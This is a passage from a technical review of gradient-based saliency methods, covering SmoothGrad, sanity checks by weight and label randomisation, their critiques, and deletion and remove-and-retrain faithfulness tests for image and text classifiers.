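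The ripple function's slope of 11 at x = 0 correctly predicts the effect of tiny changes in x, but not of changes much wider than the ripple. Every possible change to a word may likewise be too large for the gradient to predict its effect.

Some roughness, such as the arbitrary part of the gradient in DNA classifiers, can never affect a real input. Calling it noise seems fair, even though the gradient measures it correctly.

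### SmoothGrad

The most popular remedy adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) · the sum over i of ∇f(x + εᵢ)

Each εᵢ is a fresh draw of normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and N is the number of noisy copies. *SmoothGrad* (2017), which introduced the method for photographs, recommends setting σ to 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and finds little visible improvement beyond about 50 copies. Its evaluation was mostly visual, so it doesn't establish how faithful the maps are to the model.

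With enough copies, the average is the exact gradient of another function. Let f_σ(x) be the average of f(x + ε) over all possible noise. The noise doesn't depend on x, so it makes no difference whether we average first or differentiate first:

∇f_σ(x) = ∇ E[f(x + ε)] = E[∇f(x + ε)]

Here E is the average over the noise. SmoothGrad therefore explains f_σ, a smoothed version of the classifier, not the classifier that produced the verdict.

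For the ripple function, the smoothed slope is

1 + 10 · e^(−(1000σ)²/2) · cos(1000x)

With σ = 0.005, the ripple nearly disappears and the slope is 1 everywhere, but with σ = 0.0001 the ripple remains and the slope at x = 0 is 10.95. Both slopes are correct for changes in x of different sizes, so a report of SmoothGrad scores should state σ. The number of copies also matters, because with σ = 0.005 and 50 copies, the typical error of the average is about 1.0, as large as the slope itself. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes 5,000 copies.

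Over the ripple, the average of |1 + 10·cos(1000x)| is 6.4, while the average of the signed slope is 1. The absolute average measures the total distance the output travels, up and down, for each unit that x moves. A step with a steady slope of 3 would rank above the rippling step by signed average but below it by absolute average. Because absolute values don't cancel, averaging them raises the scores of steps with the roughness that SmoothGrad is meant to remove.

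The same problem can arise with words if the analyst takes the L2 norm of each noisy copy's gradient and then averages the norms, which leaves the roughness in the score. Averaging the gradient vectors before taking the norm removes it. Normalising each copy's scores before averaging also breaks the link to f_σ, because it gives the copies different weights.

The noisy copies may also be invalid inputs. In photographs, adding negative noise to a nearly black pixel can push its value below the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that such out-of-range samples add more noise to the scores, and puts their share as high as 12.6% in one experiment. With word embeddings, almost none of the noisy copies correspond to a word. Averaging over them may make the scores steadier without making them more relevant to real text.

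### Simple maps and faithful maps

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tested whether sharp changes in the network cause the noise. They trained image classifiers that were identical except for the sharpness of their units, replacing the ReLU with

SoftPlus(x; β) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βx))

This is a ReLU with a rounded corner, and the corner gets sharper as β grows. This β is unrelated to the one in residual networks. They measured the roughness of a saliency map by its expected frequency, which is high when scores vary rapidly from pixel to pixel. On all four datasets, sharper units gave rougher maps on average. They deliberately varied only the units, so this is good evidence that some of the noise comes from the network.

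The team also defines an explanation gap, the squared difference between the gradient of the classifier and the gradient of the smoother model that a method in effect explains. The vanilla gradient has a gap of zero by definition. For other methods, the smoother model is usually unavailable, so the team substitutes the change in expected frequency. The table gives both figures, multiplied by 10,000. Expected frequencies are comparable only within a row.

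| Network | Vanilla gradient | SmoothGrad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network with ReLUs | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Small network with smooth units | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| Vision transformer | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

SmoothGrad made the small ReLU network's maps 27% less rough, but it also produced the largest gap in the table. It hardly changed the other small network's maps, which were already smooth. But that network is a different classifier, so its smooth maps can't explain the ReLU network's decisions.

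The substitute measure is also a weak test of faithfulness. Two maps can be equally rough but highlight different parts of the picture, and the gap between them would still be zero. Integrated gradients has a gap of only 0.007 on the small ReLU network, although it measures something different from the vanilla gradient.

Mehrpanah and colleagues found that depth had little effect on the roughness of the maps. This is some evidence against the theory that shattering explains the noise in trained networks, although they compared scores within one map, whereas Balduzzi and colleagues measured shattering by comparing slopes at different inputs.

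All these experiments used images, and the theorem behind them assumes that neighbouring inputs are highly correlated, which holds for heart recordings but not for word embeddings. The vision transformer is the closest of these networks to a text classifier, and SmoothGrad barely changed its maps. A further comparison showed that this was due more to the transformer's architecture than to its smooth units. Transformer text classifiers may therefore have less of this kind of noise, but nobody measured it in them.

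### Training for steadier scores

Changing how a network is trained can also make it smoother. In adversarial training, the network learns to correctly classify inputs that have been slightly altered to cause as much error as possible. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) combines this with a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps.

Their mathematical argument starts from a one-layer model, f(x) = H(w · x), where H is a smooth curve. If the input moves from x to x′, the gradient changes by at most

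(the greatest curvature of H) × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

so lower curvature means steadier scores. As with the simple model of Ghorbani and colleagues, the gradient always points along w, so the bound covers changes in the size of the scores but not in their ranking.

In the experiments, adversarial training made the maps change less when the team added noise to the images, and blurring reduced the change further. The team also measured relative output stability, which compares the change in a map with the change in the logits. Lower values are better. The table shows the results for vanilla gradients, where higher sparsity means the scores concentrate on fewer pixels.

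| Images | Training | Accuracy | Sparsity | Output stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| | Adversarial and blurring | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| | Adversarial and blurring | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
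| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| | Adversarial and blurring | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Bhusal and colleagues say that blurring restores output stability. Adding it to adversarial training improved stability, but ordinary training had the best figure on every dataset. This may partly reflect how stability is measured, as the change in the maps divided by the change in the logits. Adversarial training makes the logits move less, so this ratio can get worse even if the maps have become steadier.

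Blurring lowers accuracy by 10 to 30 percentage points. Yet 65 graduate students who rated maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 gave the networks with blurring an average trust score of 3.14 out of 5, against 2.02 for the ordinary networks. The ratings show that people find cleaner maps more convincing. In a separate test that removed high-scoring pixels, vanilla gradient maps from the networks with blurring were at least as faithful to those networks as the ordinary networks' maps were to theirs.

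The team tested only small convolutional networks, not transformers. The blurring relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, so it has no obvious equivalent for sentences.

### Agreement between training runs

Studies of text classifiers show directly that the scores for a sequence can change between training runs. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) compared classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and found that they ranked the words differently. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) compared four such classifiers, using scores based on attention weights instead of plain gradients. For each text, it took the top-scoring quarter of the words from two classifiers and divided the number of words in both lists by the number in at least one. The results for ordinary classifiers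 ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, so two lists shared roughly half to three fifths of their words. Random lists would give about 0.14.

Scores may be more stable when the steps are longer. *More Than Words* (2021) found that sentence scores agreed better than word scores in most of its tests, though not on every dataset or with every method. In one comparison, two training runs gave the same top quarter of sentences in 53% of cases. A perfect match is easier for short texts, which have only one or two sentences in their top quarter.

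The most detailed recent study, *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2025), trained one speech model nine times for each of several tasks, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The tasks were to recognise the speaker, the speaker's gender, and the action, object and location in a spoken command. Accuracy was at least 99% on all of them. For each of the 36 pairs of runs on a task, the team measured the fraction of the top-scoring 20% of inputs that the two runs shared, which would be 0.2 by chance.

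Agreement was below 0.6 for most combinations of task, method and input type. Integrated gradients usually gave the highest agreement, reaching about 0.7 in one case (gender recognition from the model's internal embeddings). Combining the scores into 20-millisecond frames or whole words did not improve agreement, although combining them by sentence did for text.

The classifiers may have relied on different cues. A voice reveals the speaker's gender throughout a recording, so one run might use the first second and another the last. The runs also made somewhat different mistakes. On the recordings where at least one run was wrong, their agreement was 0.36 for gender and 0.68 for speakers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

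When Shen and colleagues altered whole words in the recordings of spoken commands and measured the effect on the output, the runs agreed much better about which words mattered. So the classifiers relied on similar words, although the gradient scores didn't show it, and different cues can't fully explain why those scores disagreed. They suggest that the effect of each tiny piece of sound is too small and noisy to measure well.

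The way they combined the scores may have made this worse. They summed the signed gradients within each frame of embeddings, which ranks frames in the same order as the mean, the reduction that did badly on BERT. A test with the L2 norm would show how much of the disagreement came from the gradients and how much from the sum.

How much disagreement between training runs matters depends on the claim. Scores used to explain one classifier's prediction only need to be faithful to that classifier. But a claim that pauses in speech reveal the speaker's identity is about the data, so it needs a ranking that holds across many runs. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) has a design suited to claims about the data. It trained 200 copies of a text classifier, kept those with statistically similar accuracy, and compared their explanations only on texts that all of them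 classified the same way.

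## Whether the scores depend on what the model learned

Scores that differ between two good classifiers are a nuisance. It would be worse if a trained classifier and one with random weights got the same scores, because the scores then couldn't show anything that the classifier had learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built two tests on this idea. Their argument is short:

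1. Training stores what a network has learned in its weights, so an explanation of what it learned should change when random numbers replace those weights.
2. Some popular methods produce maps that hardly change.
3. Those maps therefore don't explain what the network learned.

The vanilla gradient meets the requirement in a linear model. If f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give new scores. An edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture, fails the requirement because it uses no classifier, yet its output looks much like the maps from some explanation methods.

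The team also examined a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass, gave virtually identical maps for the trained network and for one with random weights.

The first premise doesn't require every part of a map to change, because an untrained network already responds to some patterns more than others. Suppose a network slides one small filter along a heart recording, applies a ReLU at each place and adds up the results. The gradient for a reading depends on the filter and on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units stays the same along a flat stretch but can change at a sudden jump, so the gradient can mark the jump even if the filter's weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues show the same effect for edges in pictures.

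### The two tests

In the weight-randomisation test, the team computed a map for a trained network, replaced weights with random numbers and computed the map again. In the cascading version, they randomised the layers in turn, from the output layer down, until no trained weights remained. In the other version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the rest.

The label-randomisation test compared the saliency maps of two networks. One was trained on images with the correct labels. The other was trained on images with shuffled labels until it got more than 95% of those labels right. It could do so only by memorising them, and its accuracy on new images was no better than chance.

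The weight test used Inception v3, a large network for photographs, and two kinds of smaller network trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. The label test used only the smaller networks. The team measured similarity in four ways:

- the rank correlation of the signed scores
- the rank correlation of their absolute values
- SSIM, which compares the averages and variation of small patches
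- a HOG correlation, which compares the directions of edges in each part of the map

As a check, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. All four measures were within 0.002 of zero on average.

### Which methods passed

The vanilla gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. SmoothGrad's maps changed substantially in the label test. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Their maps stayed almost the same in the weight test, however much of the network the team randomised. The guided backpropagation maps changed in the label test but still highlighted most of the digit.

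For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the scores kept their signs. With signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the team randomised the top layers of Inception v3. The maps of absolute values stayed similar to the originals, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights.

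Multiplying by the input explains this. Suppose 80% of a picture is black (zero), and we multiply the picture by two unrelated random gradients to get two maps. Both maps are zero on the black pixels. If we rank pixels by absolute value, the black ones tie for last place in both maps, and the rank correlation is 0.98. If we keep the signs, it is about 0, because half of the other pixels now rank below the black ones, and a different half in each map. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which tests integrated gradients on a weather model, avoids rank correlation because many near-zero scores would similarly inflate it.

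The plain gradient was one of the methods that passed the tests in the 2018 paper, although people sometimes cite that paper as evidence against gradients in general. For example, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) summarises it as showing that most gradient-based methods ignore both the weights and the labels.

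### What passing leaves open

Sarpong and Commey call the two checks necessary but not sufficient. For example, the toy classifier's gradient would almost certainly change if the weights were randomized, so it would pass. Yet it gives a score of zero to the two steps that together support the verdict.

Developers can also change a method so that it passes the sanity checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) does this for gradient times input by comparing the gradients of every class's logit and setting some features' scores to zero. The paper claims only that this may improve the maps.

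Both tests also check only that the scores change when the classifier changes, and not that they stay the same when it does. The input-shift test of Kindermans and colleagues checks part of this second requirement. The gradient of a single logit can violate the requirement because of the arbitrary term that all the logits can share. Deliberate training can also change a classifier's gradients without a matching change in its predictions.

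The label test compares two separately trained networks, and scores can differ between training runs even when the labels are the same. Showing that the labels caused a change therefore requires a control, which is a third network trained on the correct labels from a different random start.

### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a map may be the same for a random network and a trained one because it is right for both. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network may respond mostly to the digit, as a trained one should. The two maps would then match, and we couldn't judge the method from the match. In causal inference terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which pictures the analyst tests.

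They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map for a trained network should differ from that of a random one. In one task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Both networks were 99% accurate. In another task, they placed two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy.

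On these tasks, the vanilla gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object and gave visibly different maps for random networks than for trained ones. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the tests give no reason to prefer one method over the other.

They judged the maps by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues warned about, but they knew the right answer in advance. Their result refutes the broad claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. But with ordinary photographs, a user who sees a plausible outline still can't tell whether it depends on training. Yona and Greenfeld accept the first premise but worry that it may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

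### Noise and surviving layers

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that the tests give good scores to noise. They prove that the expected SSIM between two maps is lowest when the maps are uncorrelated, provided the maps don't tend to vary in opposite directions. A method that returned new random numbers each time would therefore get an excellent score.

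Ordinary correlation has the same weakness. A method that ignores the network and always returns one fixed pattern plus fresh noise can seem to pass the test. Without the noise, the correlation between its two maps is 1. If the noise has nine times the variance of the pattern, the correlation is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Gradients are often noisy, so noise may explain part of their success.

The other objection concerns the order of randomisation. Starting at the top leaves the lower layers intact, so we can write the network as

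f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ is the trained lower part and g the randomised upper part. If φ ignores an input, the whole network ignores it, whatever g does. Suppose the lower layers of a review classifier have learned to discard punctuation. A faithful method should then give punctuation a score of zero both before and after g becomes random, and this agreement makes the maps more similar.

Large signals also tend to pass through randomised layers. If a unit receives one value ten times as large as another and its weights are random, the smaller value has the larger effect only about 6% of the time. Residual connections preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the logits before and after were strongly correlated. The network's outputs had barely changed, so a faithful saliency map shouldn't have changed much either.

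They also compared the ranking of methods with the results of a different test, which blurs the highest-scoring regions of a photograph and measures how far the output falls. Guided backpropagation did much better than the vanilla gradient on this test, although it had done worse under randomisation. A ranking from one test therefore needn't hold for another. The blurring result doesn't show that the gradient is unfaithful, since blurring a region is a large change and the gradient describes very small ones.

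Binder and colleagues agree that destroying the weights should affect an explanation. They advise using the tests only to check whether it does, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two ways to repair the weight test. The "smooth" version averages each method's scores over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them, and randomises the weights from the bottom layer up. Averaging made the gradient-based methods do clearly worse on the test and hardly affected guided backpropagation, as one would expect if noise had been improving the gradient-based methods' results.

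But the effect on the overall comparison was small. The largest gap in SSIM between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. So the noise that averaging removes explains only a small part of the original differences.

The "efficient" version doesn't compare two maps at all. It sorts the scores into bins by value, computes the entropy of the bins (how evenly the scores are spread over them), and measures how much this rises when the whole network is random:

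(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

A random network's output is less certain, so the team expects a faithful explanation to become less orderly too. On this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient-based methods, and no method was best on every task.

This version solves the noise problem by ignoring which step has which score, so it is a poor test for anyone who wants to know which step mattered. If four steps score 5, 1, 1 and 1 before randomisation and 1, 1, 1 and 5 after it, the entropy is the same and the result is zero, even though the highest score has moved from the first step to the last.

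Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests are, by checking whether their results stay stable under minor disturbances and change under major ones. A perfect test scores 1. The original test was never the best of the three in 16 comparisons, but the margins were often small, and the best result was only 0.74.

The scores from every method they tried changed to some degree under randomisation, including those from guided backpropagation. If we follow Binder and colleagues and treat the test as yes-or-no, every method passes. The test can still rule out a method that works like an edge detector, but passing it is weak evidence in a method's favour.

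### Text classifiers

Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran both tests on a BERT classifier of film-review sentences. For the weight test, they randomised the layers from the top down, with ten random trials at each stage. They used integrated gradients with and without the usual multiplication by the difference from the baseline.

The multiplication made a large difference with photographs, where the usual form kept about twice as much SSIM as the other, but little difference with text. For text, the median cosine similarity between the original and randomised scores was close to zero for both forms, and the scores looked arbitrary as soon as the top layer was randomised. They also looked quite different after training on shuffled labels. The team concludes that scores for text are more sensitive to the weights than scores for photographs.

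The evidence is thin, since the similarity results come from one sentence and a follow-up with ten. The way each word's values were reduced to a single score may also explain much of these results. The team summed the signed values over each word's embedding and suggests that positive and negative values cancel. This sum ranks words the same way as the mean, whose sign seemed unreliable in the planted-word tests. A score with a nearly random sign will pass the similarity test for the same reason that noise does.

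Nobody appears to have published this test for the vanilla gradient on text. The L2 norm, which found planted words in BERT almost every time, is the version most worth testing. Cosine similarity would be the wrong measure for it, because norms are never negative, and unrelated lists of non-negative scores can still have a high cosine similarity. For two long, unrelated lists of scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is about 0.75. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that after an image transformer was fully randomised, one kind of map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, but the top tenths of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, when chance would give 0.10.

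Position could also keep gradient norms similar before and after training, since the U-shaped pattern in language models can appear with random weights and remain in the trained model. The last word might therefore score highest in both a trained and an untrained transformer without any fault in the method.

Randomizing the weights of a fine-tuned classifier also erases more than the analyst may want, because most of what BERT has learned about language comes from its earlier, general training. To find out what the film-review labels added, one could compare the finished classifier with the model before fine-tuning. Yona and Greenfeld included such a comparison for their paired photographs, and the network without fine-tuning highlighted both pictures.

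### Results from 2026

*Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) applied the weight test to VGG16, an image classifier, randomising only its last three layers. The table gives the average similarity between the maps before and after randomising, so lower values mean a larger change. Deconvolution is a relative of guided backpropagation.

| Method | Rank correlation | HOG correlation | SSIM |
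|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.416 | 0.188 | 0.353 |
| Gradient times input | 0.082 | 0.313 | 0.621 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.102 | 0.303 | 0.584 |
| Deconvolution | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.481 |

Which methods changed the most depends on the measure. Of the four, the vanilla gradient changed the most by HOG and SSIM, but it changed less than gradient times input or integrated gradients by rank correlation. This may be because the software used takes absolute values of the vanilla gradient by default, which removes the signs. Deconvolution's ranking of the pixels stayed almost exactly the same, yet by SSIM it changed more than gradient times input.

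*Playing the network backward* (2026) randomised every layer of the same kind of network and obtained a rank correlation of 0.013 for the vanilla gradient, using absolute values. This is much lower than 0.416, as Binder and colleagues would predict if unrandomised lower layers keep the maps similar, though the two studies also differ in other ways. For an image transformer, the correlation was −0.003. According to the paper, sensitivity to the weights doesn't imply faithfulness.

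Averaged gradients can look much worse. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop-disease classifiers, tested SmoothGrad on 40 pictures from four apple classes. The rank correlation between the trained network's maps and the randomized network's maps was 0.75 when only the output layer was random and 0.81 when the last block of layers was random too. It fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 as earlier blocks were randomized. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test and that low-level image structure determines much of its map. That may be right, but the high correlations come from networks whose lower layers were still trained. A completely random network gives better evidence of how much the map depends on the image alone, and its correlation was much lower, at 0.26.

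### One step in one sequence

These studies test how a method behaves over many inputs, so the fact that gradients passed doesn't explain why "brilliant" scored highest in one review.

The overall similarity for a single sequence is also unreliable when the sequence is short. The rank correlation between two unrelated rankings of n steps varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.07 for 200 words, 0.23 for 20 words and 0.5 for five sentences. A correlation of 0.4 between a trained and a random classifier would be very unlikely to arise by chance for the 200-word review, but could easily do so for the five sentences.

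An analyst can instead apply the test to the step itself. Suppose "brilliant" has 30% of the total score in the trained classifier, but less than 10% in 98 of 100 copies with different random weights. Training is then very probably responsible for the high share. Shares are better than raw scores here because random weights can change the size of every gradient.

If the last word also scores 30% in the trained classifier, but scores about 30% in most of the random copies too, its score isn't evidence of anything learned, because the architecture alone would produce it. The classifier may still rely on that word, just as a trained network can rely on a digit that a random network also highlights. For "brilliant", the comparison shows that training made the classifier sensitive to the word, but it doesn't show that the word contributed much to the verdict.

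Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, chose the raw gradient partly because it passes basic sanity checks. They applied it to a network that scores moves in a simple grid game. The network's input is a picture before the move and another after it, and it should output 1 when the player reaches a goal square and 0 otherwise. It needs the first picture to do this properly, because the player covers the goal in the second. But the gradient was far larger for the second picture.

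Michaud and colleagues hypothesized from this that the network was only checking whether a goal was visible after the move, and they made pictures to test it. With no goal anywhere, the network gave a score close to 1 instead of 0. With two goals, one of which the player had just reached, it gave a score close to 0 instead of 1.

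## Testing step scores by deletion and planted answers

Michaud and colleagues changed the pictures and watched the output to check what their gradient map suggested. Deletion tests make this kind of check systematically, over many inputs and several scoring methods. Other tests use data in which the researchers already know which steps the scores should pick out.

### The deletion test

The usual procedure has four steps:

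1. Score every step and rank the steps from highest to lowest.
2. Replace the top step with something uninformative, such as a mask token or a grey pixel, and rerun the classifier.
3. Do the same for the top two steps, the top three and so on.
4. Compare the outputs with those from removing steps in random order.

The faster the output falls, the better the ranking. Many studies also include the reverse test, which keeps only the top steps and checks how much of the output remains.

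Suppose a review has five words, and the classifier's logit is the sum of their contributions, which are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. A second classifier adds 9 if the review contains at least one of "brilliant", "superb" and "wonderful", 2 for "funny" and 1 for "short". For a review with all five words, the Shapley values are 3 each for "brilliant", "superb" and "wonderful", 2 for "funny" and 1 for "short". The table shows the logit as we remove words in the correct order and, on average, in random order.

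| Words removed | Sum, correct order | Sum, random order | Redundant, correct order | Redundant, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 11.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the second classifier, the correct ranking looks worse than random until the third word of praise is deleted. If a ranking wrongly put "funny" and "short" first, deleting those two words would lower the logit to 9, so a test that stopped there would score that ranking above the correct one.

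### Deleted inputs are unlike the training data

The main objection to deletion tests is that the classifier was never trained on inputs with missing steps. Its output may fall because the input is unfamiliar, not because the missing steps mattered.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. Their network classified 76.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the useful information.

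They therefore proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which removes the top-scoring pixels from every training and test picture, trains new networks on the altered pictures, and compares their accuracy with that of networks trained after random removal. If the ranking is good, removing its top-scoring pixels should lower accuracy more than removing pixels at random.

The plain gradient did worse than random on this test for all three collections of photographs. Each network in the table was given only 10% of the pixels.

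| Photographs | Random 10% left | Top 90% by gradient removed | Top 10% by gradient kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.5% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Birdsnap | 38.1% | 56.1% | 57.5% |
| Food 101 | 68.4% | 78.4% | 78.8% |

Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by the signed gradient, and the last two columns suggest that this choice explains the result, which people often cite as proof that gradients are useless. Keeping the top 10% keeps the pixels with the most positive slopes, and removing the top 90% keeps those with the most negative. Both groups were about equally informative, and more informative than random pixels. So the ranking had probably put useful pixels at both ends, and the test treated one end as unimportant.

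Squaring the gradients, which ranks pixels by magnitude alone, made them only slightly better than random, so the sign explains why the unsquared gradients did worse than random.

Averaging squared gradients over noisy copies of the picture did far better, cutting ImageNet accuracy to 11%. Hooker and colleagues noticed that this method tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. A network can predict a missing pixel from its neighbours but not a missing object, so the test may favour smooth maps for that reason alone. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps.

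### Retraining tests a different model

Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but only by replacing the classifier being tested. The new network may rely on pixels that the original ignored, so its accuracy reflects the information left in the data, not what the original classifier used.

An experiment on artificial data by Hooker and colleagues shows the difference, although they use it to argue for retraining. Each data point has 16 features, and only four carry information about the label. All 16 also contain the same random noise, in different amounts. In their view, the worst possible ranking puts the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, removing features in that order quickly lowered accuracy, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until informative features were removed.

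But the original linear model does use the 12 features to estimate the disturbance and subtract it, as the heart monitor's classifier did with the wrist sensor. Deleting the features without retraining showed that this model relies on them, even though retraining showed that the label can be predicted without them.

The retrained network can also use the pattern of deletions as a clue. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* points this out for the positions of missing pixels. For an example in text, suppose the scores explain the correct label, and the test masks "bad" in negative reviews because it supports that label. Any "bad" that remains is then probably in a positive review. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, call this class leakage. They argue that it can make a method look less faithful than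 it is, but not more faithful.

### Recursive masking for text

Madsen and colleagues also changed the test to deal with redundancy. They mask the top 10% of words, retrain, compute new scores with the retrained model, and mask the next 10%. If "brilliant" is masked and the retrained model relies on "superb" instead, a faithful method should rank "superb" first. On the artificial data above, ranking by the weights of a linear model gave the same result as a perfect ranking under this recursive test, but not under the ordinary retraining test.

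They applied the test to RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, and to an LSTM with attention. Their score is the area between the random curve and the method's curve, as a percentage of the largest possible area. A score of 0 means the method does only as well as random. A method would score 100 if performance dropped immediately to the level it reaches when every word is masked.

| Dataset | RoBERTa, L2 norm | RoBERTa, dot product | LSTM, L2 norm | LSTM, dot product |
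|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 25 | 17 | 3 | 28 |
| SST review sentences | 26 | 19 | 8 | 28 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 51 | 41 | 19 | −11 |
| Anemia, medical records | 18 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Diabetes, medical records | 58 | 53 | 57 | 34 |
| bAbI-1, artificial stories | 64 | 52 | 66 | 71 |
| bAbI-2, artificial stories | 58 | 48 | 66 | 67 |
| bAbI-3, artificial stories | 34 | 22 | 73 | 54 |

On RoBERTa, the gradient norm scored higher than both random masking and the dot product on all eight datasets, though some of its leads over the dot product are within the margin of error. On film reviews, the dot product scored higher than the norm for the LSTM. In the planted-shortcut experiment, the norm again did better for BERT, and the dot product did better for the LSTM on single tokens. The two tests are built so differently that their agreement is unlikely to be accidental.

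Integrated gradients, which took about 50 times as much computation, did better than the norm on RoBERTa on both sets of film reviews and on the sentence pairs. On the third set of artificial stories, it scored −28.

Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that retraining evaluates a type of model on a task, not one particular trained model. Because the method is recursive, it also evaluates a series of rankings from a series of models, whereas an analyst usually has one ranking from one model.

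*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids the repeated retraining by fine-tuning the classifier on masked text from the start. Masked inputs then resemble its training data, so the recursive test can run on that one model. This doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing classifier.

### Controlling how much text remains

Some deletion tests are also unfair because they keep each word with a probability equal to its score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If a method gives high scores overall, the test keeps more words and the method does better, even if it ranks the words poorly. A 2026 protocol for language models that generate text deals with this problem.

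*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* reports that, on film reviews, random scores got 0.132 on such a test and the plain gradient got 0.087. But the random scores kept 80 words on average, while the gradient's kept 21.

The protocol raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(s₁^α + … + s_m^α) / m = π

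For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 would keep 1.1 of three words on average. With α = 0.5 they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which keep 1.6 words on average and leave the order unchanged. The test compares methods at the same π, for values from 0.05 to 0.95, by measuring how far the model's output probabilities move.

The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral on five datasets. When the test kept the high-scoring words, the plain gradient beat random scores in all ten combinations of model and dataset. When the test removed those words, the gradient beat random scores in only six combinations, and it did worse than random on short film-review sentences with both models.

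This fits redundancy, since a few strong words can be enough for a verdict without being necessary for it. But the scoring methods generally beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5, and the results don't show whether the models need more context or the methods rank the top words in the wrong order. The protocol also removes a word by setting its embedding to zero, so the inputs are still unnatural.

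### When the right answer is known

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption that pixels with larger slopes matter more for the prediction. In their first test, a variant of retraining, they trained one network on images that kept only the pixels with the largest slopes and another on images that kept only those with the smallest, then subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. A negative difference means that the pixels with the smallest slopes were more useful for prediction, contrary to the assumption.

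Simple networks trained on photographs of house numbers passed, but the team concludes that ordinary networks can grossly violate the assumption. Adversarially trained networks satisfied it fairly well.

To find out why, Shah and colleagues made pictures with two blocks, one above the other. One block holds a handwritten digit that determines the class, and the other holds a fixed pattern with no information. The digit is equally likely to be in either position. In ordinary networks, the gradient highlighted both blocks, while in adversarially trained ones it highlighted only the digit. They call the highlighting of both blocks feature leakage, because the map also shows where the digit appears in other pictures.

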